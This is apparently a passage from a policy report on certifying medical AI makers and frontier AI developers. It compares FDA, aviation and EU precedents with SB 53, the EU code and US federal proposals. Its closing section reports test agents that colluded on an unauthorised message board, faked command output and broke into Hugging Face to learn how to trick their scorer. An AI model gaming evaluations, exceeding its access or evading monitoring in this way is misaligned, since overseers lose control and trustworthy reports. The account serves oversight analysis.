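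On 18 July the FDA revoked the designation. Three patients had died, apparently of acute liver failure, after treatment with gene therapies that used the virus. Two were young people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the third was an adult in a trial for a different muscle disease, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025). The FDA said the evidence was no longer enough to show that more than one drug could use the technology without reducing safety. Sarepta had disclosed the first death in March, over two months before it received the designation.

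Revoking the designation did not take any treatment off the market. The FDA used a separate power to halt the trials, and it asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, its approved treatment for Duchenne. The company refused at first but agreed within days. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) reports that Sarepta had resumed shipments for patients who can walk by the end of July, after investigators concluded that the death of a boy in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment. Shipments for other patients stayed on hold.

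When the FDA approved Elevidys for patients who can't walk, it required Sarepta to confirm the benefit later. Two of the deaths were in that group. The 2026 paper proposes the same kind of arrangement for AI, with approval before the benefit is confirmed. Such an arrangement depends heavily on the regulator's power to stop sales quickly when the later evidence is bad.

The shared technology also helped, because a death among patients with one disease alerted the FDA to a possible danger for patients with another. Regulators who track which AI products share a foundation model could issue the same kind of warning. But the episode left little confidence in the designation. BioCentury's *As Sarepta loses platform designation, pathway's future is uncertain* (2025) describes Sarepta's designation as the only one the FDA had granted, and asks whether a suitable use for the pathway exists yet.

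### A certified company that deceived its auditors

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants while holding a European quality certificate from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. Its technical file described an approved medical silicone, but the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial one. Auditors announced their visits, and staff hid the evidence beforehand. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, some 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

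A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. Courts found it harder to decide what the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, owed patients. In February 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to arrive unannounced, test devices or examine business records, but had to act once they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland that June. In France, after several conflicting judgments, two appeal courts held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. It maintained that it, too, was a victim of the fraud.

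Checking PIP's purchases against its sales would probably have exposed it, because the company bought far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that auditors make unannounced visits and compare the amounts of important raw materials with the number of finished products. The 2017 regulation made unannounced visits compulsory.

An AI company could deceive its assessors in a similar way, by testing one version and selling another. The equivalent of counting silicone would be to visit hospitals unannounced and compare the digital fingerprint of the installed software with that of the version the assessors examined.

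### When the company's employees act for the regulator

The weakness in the Boeing 737 MAX's certification was different. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. The new aircraft had software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Regulators grounded every 737 MAX in the world, and the American grounding lasted 20 months.

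Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some FAA staff who needed to know about the change did not know about it. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently, and found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who represented the agency. A House of Representatives committee reached similar conclusions in September 2020, blaming faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

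In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots. After Boeing breached the 2021 agreement and reached another settlement, a judge dismissed the case against the company in November 2025.

Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates findings on those systems. The FAA also individually approves the company employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with them.

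The FAA withdrew part of Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft but let the company keep designing and building them. In 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. It began to return that job only in September 2025, when its inspectors and Boeing started issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

The main lesson of MCAS for AI is that a component's role can grow after an assessor has examined it. If the maker of the stroke software began using the software's score to recommend treatment, the code might hardly change, but the original assessment would no longer cover the danger.

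### Who should do the checking

The FDA may not be able to do all this work. At a congressional hearing in 2024, reported in Fox's *House Health Subcommittee grills FDA leaders over med device missteps*, Jeff Shuren said the agency would never have the resources to review everything AI would produce. He wanted outside organisations to certify products, which he said would need help from Congress. Outside reviewers already have a small role, as 437 of the 903 AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied were eligible for review by an FDA-accredited company.

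The difficulty is that manufacturers usually choose and pay such reviewers. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013. Some factories kept hiring their own environmental auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone recheck part of their work. The independent auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited later polluted less. A factory's emissions are easier to measure than a company's safety culture, but the remedy would transfer well. The regulator could collect a fixed fee, choose the assessor, and repeat some of the assessments itself.

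Shared testing laboratories have a similar problem with independence. At the same hearing, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks asked whether the FDA would hand certification to the Coalition for Health AI, whose founding members include Google and Microsoft. She saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture". Shuren replied that the coalition did not review applications for the FDA and that he had told it to include more device makers.

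Shared laboratories could at least reduce the advantage of large firms. *Ecosystem Capabilities for Total Product Lifecycle Oversight of AI/ML Medical Devices* (Amador, 2025) argues that only large manufacturers can afford independent validation, and recommends shared facilities like those the European Union funds. Amador works for a consultancy that sells compliance services, but sharing would lower the cost for each manufacturer. If eight competing makers shared the sealed set of stroke scans priced earlier, which is replaced every year, each would pay about $100,000 over three years.

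Appraisals are harder to share because an assessor has to study each company separately, so the fixed cost of an appraisal still favours large firms. The FDA already charges small businesses a quarter of the normal 510(k) fee and could discount appraisals in the same way, but someone else would have to pay the difference.

### Loosening review by stages

A regulator can supervise a company closely at first and relax its oversight in stages, instead of deciding at the start whether to trust it. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of topical products. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each decision afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks only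 a weekly sample. The pilot lasts a year, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

The sample sizes suit the risk fairly well. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, they can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3 percent. After 500 with no errors, the limit is 0.6 percent. The last stage is much weaker, because if 1 percent of prescriptions are wrong, a weekly sample of 20 has only an 18 percent chance of including one. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but the reviewers also check prescriptions rather than their results, so they may never hear about a patient whose skin reacted badly.

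The same thresholds would be too low for the stroke software. Its first 500 scans would include about 25 blockages, and catching all 25 would show only that it probably catches at least 89 percent of them. A regulator should therefore count relevant cases, such as confirmed strokes, and let the maker move to the next stage only if the results are good enough.

Stages could also apply to updates. The maker might release its retrained classifier to ten hospitals first, where a loss of 10 percentage points would cause about four extra misses a month instead of 83. Evidence would accumulate more slowly, since those hospitals together see only about 42 blockages a month. A replacement foundation model should go back to the first stage, because the existing record covers only the old version.

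This approach is easier for newcomers than certification based on a track record. A start-up could begin with one product under close supervision and earn more freedom as results came in. It would not need an earlier clearance, which Harrison.ai's petition would have required.

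## Certifying frontier AI developers instead of each model

Medical device makers need permission to sell their products, so certification could offer them a lighter version of the existing review. But no American statute requires frontier AI developers to get a licence before releasing a general-purpose model, and lawmakers are still debating whether rules should apply to the models, their uses or the companies that build them.

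### The argument for regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that rules for frontier AI should apply to the companies that develop it. Its sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and lawmakers could count spending on computing power instead. The paper estimates that five to ten American companies build frontier systems.

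Earlier proposals mostly used a model's size to decide whether to regulate it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (basic calculations such as multiplications). That month, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Such models also do better with more computing time per question, which a training threshold doesn't measure. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold eventually covers ordinary models too.

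The operations are also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, the computing used to generate artificial training data, and any learning after release. A developer near the threshold could choose whichever counting method kept it below. Lawmakers could instead base coverage on dangerous behaviour, but then developers would have a reason not to look for it.

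Some dangers don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company that has a highly capable agent without secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model with that information. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is very dangerous alone.

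They compare frontier AI with banking. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug riskier, so regulators can concentrate on the drug, but a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails. Medical AI falls between the two, because regulators clear it like a drug but its maker can keep changing it after sale.

The paper leaves open what a covered developer would have to do. The lightest option would require the company to disclose how it trains models, tests them and guards against insider threats. The heaviest resembles nuclear regulation, with licences and constant inspection. In between, a law could require written procedures for managing risk, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for especially risky decisions.

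Certifying developers also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Frontier developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and give them new tools, so any definition would probably catch trivial changes or miss important ones. Instead, a developer could report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in everything it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model. But the developer will often be the one deciding what is "substantial", just as the maker of a 510(k) device decides which changes are "significant".

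### Regulating a company is different from certifying it

This proposal does not certify developers. Its spending threshold determines which companies have duties, and even a very badly run company can exceed it, whereas a certificate would record a finding that the company is well run. A law could also regulate developers as companies and still require a test of every model. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for requirements on models, as long as these are part of a wider regime.

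The two ideas therefore need different evidence. Certification depends on predicting from a company's procedures whether its next model will be safe, but Ball and Ramakrishnan can be right about whom the law should cover even if nobody can make that prediction. The FDA's precertification pilot never tested whether such predictions work for device makers, and a regulator would find this even harder to test with only five to ten frontier developers to compare.

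The small number of frontier developers helps in other respects. The fixed cost of an appraisal is a strong argument against certifying small device makers, but it would hardly matter to companies that spend billions of dollars a year.

### The case for rules about models and uses

The most serious objection is that a good company can release a dangerous model. Developers often learn what a model will do only by testing it, and the results of the narrow fine-tuning experiments described earlier surprised even specialists. Testing a model provides direct evidence of how it behaves. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes voluntary agreements under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests major developers' models before release, focusing on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons.

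Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". A model's danger depends partly on the tools, safeguards and monitoring around it, all of which can change after the test. It therefore makes sense to examine the company too and to test again after such changes, but not to skip the first test.

Regulating how AI is used puts the check where the harm would happen. Device law already works this way, since the FDA reviews a stroke product regardless of which model it contains. This approach also leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that users can't detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and may be the ones deceived. They also warn that such rules can apply very broadly. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially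 affects access to jobs, loans and other services. In their reading, it might have covered an employer that merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A narrower bill could fix that, but it wouldn't answer the objection about deception.

A developer could evade a spending threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

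As methods spread, a company that spends far less than $1 billion might build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating large developers may then be inadequate and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They would keep the rules for the largest companies, whose most advanced systems would still pose distinctive risks, and invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. A capability test that applied to any developer would cover some of the models these rules miss, if the regulator knew the models existed.

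### California's mixture

Existing laws combine the two approaches. California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law therefore keeps the kind of threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise, but uses it to decide which companies have duties.

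| What a large developer must do | Applies to | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | The company | Review it at least once a year, and explain any material change within 30 days |
| Publish a report with summaries of its risk assessments | Each new or "substantially modified" frontier model | By the day of release |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models | The company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses |
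| Report critical safety incidents | The company | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It forbids false statements about these risks. It doesn't require the state to approve a framework or a model. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

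By August 2026 three states had enacted laws requiring frontier safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. ARI objects that such state laws don't guarantee that a framework is any good. For example, a developer could promise to test for hacking ability once a year, keep the promise, and still miss most of the danger.

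### Europe's rule for similar models

The European Union has come closer to re-assessing only what is new. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, separate from the rules for high-risk systems described earlier. Providers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety chapter for the European Commission.

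A company that signs the code adopts one framework for all its models. The framework sets out how the company measures risk, what level it accepts and who is responsible. At least once a year after a model goes on sale, the company checks whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. It also writes a report on each model, explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning no longer hold. The company must normally give the report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, but it doesn't have to wait for approval.

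If the company deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its explanation, it must repeat the risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The company must therefore judge which evidence still applies after a change, which is difficult even for the stroke software, with its single task and five components.

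The code makes a further concession for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the company already knows. The comparison model, or safe reference model, must meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has its report.
2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the company's own models.
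3. The company has no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference model separately for each risk. It must look for new dangers and foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant short benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to make the new model materially more dangerous. It has to allow a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

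If a model passes for a given risk, the company doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release or give independent researchers free access to study that risk afterwards. If the model passes for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates that the code otherwise requires for its most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company doesn't have to publish summaries for such models. The company must still do its own assessment and send the AI Office a report justifying the comparison.

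Suppose a developer has fully assessed its flagship model and now wants to release a smaller, cheaper one. The code requires every signatory to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The smaller model scores six points higher than the flagship on hacking tests, but no higher on tests for the other three risks. If it meets the other conditions, the developer needs outside evaluators only for cyberattacks.

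That is a sensible way to divide the work, but it has the same weakness as the approval policies that allowed medical software to decline gradually. The criteria compare each model only with its reference, and once the small model has been through the company's own assessment, it can serve as the reference for the next model. If the developer disregards a gain of one point each time, the tenth model could score ten points higher than the last one that outsiders tested. The AI Office could prevent this drift by requiring a reference that outside evaluators had examined.

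The first reference model may never have had a full assessment either, since any model already on sale in July 2025 can qualify without one. Short benchmarks mainly measure ability, so they could miss a loss of safeguards caused by fine-tuning. The code covers such changes in behaviour only if they are "known".

If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the tests it skipped. That is a long time for a widely used model to stay on sale without those tests.

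Whether the concession is worthwhile depends on how much it saves and how severe a missed danger could be. Suppose outside evaluation costs $2 million and a missed danger causes $1 billion in damage, the figure in California's definition. Skipping the evaluation is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a disaster by less than 0.2 percentage points. That seems plausible for a model clearly weaker than its reference, but much less certain for one just inside the margin.

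The code's chairs wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider thresholds based on other factors, including capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan made the same complaint about model thresholds, but the chairs' remedy still focuses on models.

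### Washington's competing plans

Federal policy is less settled. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs three agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Coverage therefore depends on what a model can do rather than on its training or its developer's spending.

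The agencies must also design a voluntary framework for early access. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that the government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in a May draft. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or clearance before release.

Practice may be stricter. ARI wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. If these accounts are right, the United States already has a form of per-model clearance but no published standards for it. Developers then can't know what evidence to prepare, and nobody can say which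 parts of the review a company audit might replace.

Congress has considered several ways to combine oversight of AI developers with oversight of individual models. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws for three years, and that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and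 let the government block unsafe models.

ARI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also each published a blueprint for federal legislation. ARI's plan would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This is close to one of the combined thresholds Ball and Ramakrishnan thought worth considering. ARI wants the regulator to review the computing threshold regularly and eventually replace it with one based on capability.

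By early December three more bills were competing in Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who does the examining | What makes it different |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests before internal as well as external use, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
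| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence for each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| ARI blueprint | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | Examines the developer's practices as well as its models |

None of these plans lets a well-run company skip testing its models. The SAFE AI Act would put government staff inside the companies mainly to test models more closely. The bill's timetable is also awkward, because the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

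### Private auditors and certifiers

The federal government has meanwhile asked companies to arrange audits themselves. On 30 September 2026 the White House announced a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed in December that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, although the agreement remains nonbinding. The two sides also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

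Under these deadlines, audits will begin before the companies have settled the standards for their controls. Without a standard, an auditor can describe what a company does but can't easily judge whether it is good enough. The FDA had the same problem in its precertification pilot.

ARI distinguishes between checking whether a company follows its own framework (compliance) and checking whether that framework meets federal standards (adequacy). It would let accredited private firms help with compliance checks but would never delegate the judgement of adequacy. ARI also wants both inspections of the company and tests of its models. Tests can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while inspections can reveal that the company never ran the tests.

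ARI believes that no healthy market in private verification exists yet, so the government would do all the examinations at first, with a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. If enough accredited firms appeared, each developer would face two examinations for each type of risk, one by the government and one by a firm the developer chose. In a final phase, the government could assign a second private firm to take over much of its part, but it would always do some of the examinations itself.

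It is important that the government chooses the second firm, because a firm that wants a developer's business next year has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors hired by the factories in the Indian pollution experiment.

Ball has separately proposed a scheme much closer to true certification. The government would license private bodies to set standards and certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Unlike the promise of a shorter review, this protection could attract developers even in a country with no formal review. But it would also remove some of the legal pressure on them to be careful, and if a certifier was too lenient, people harmed by a model might have nobody to sue.

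### A test case from inside OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the research groups METR and Redwood Research found. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in separate, isolated computing environments. On 8 July one agent, having found no legitimate solution to its task, set up an unauthorised message board. Over the week the investigation covered, about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for attacking was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

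Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, so a review at release would have come too late, however strict it was. Earlier review, such as the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use, would have been better timed. But someone has to run a model to find out how well it can hack, and this attack happened during such a test. The safety of the test depends on the company's networks, logs and staff, so an outsider has to examine those too.

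Oversight of the company would have had a better chance of catching the problem. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, about two months before the attack. An examiner who read the logs in June could have asked why supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but an annual audit in March would have been too early to find them.

That is still a guess, because the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards from the investigation. The findings therefore can't show whether a competent outsider would have noticed the danger and made OpenAI act on it.

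Company-level rules were also in force when the attack happened. SB 53 already required OpenAI to report on catastrophic risk from internal use. It isn't clear that the attack counted as a "critical safety incident" under that law. Most of the definition requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some agents did fake the output of their commands, but the investigators found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The European code is clearer, and calls for a report within five days of a company learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

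The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. METR had already documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies. If every leading developer has this problem, a certificate would do little to separate the safe ones from the rest. A regulator would probably learn more from examiners stationed at each company who can read its logs during tests.
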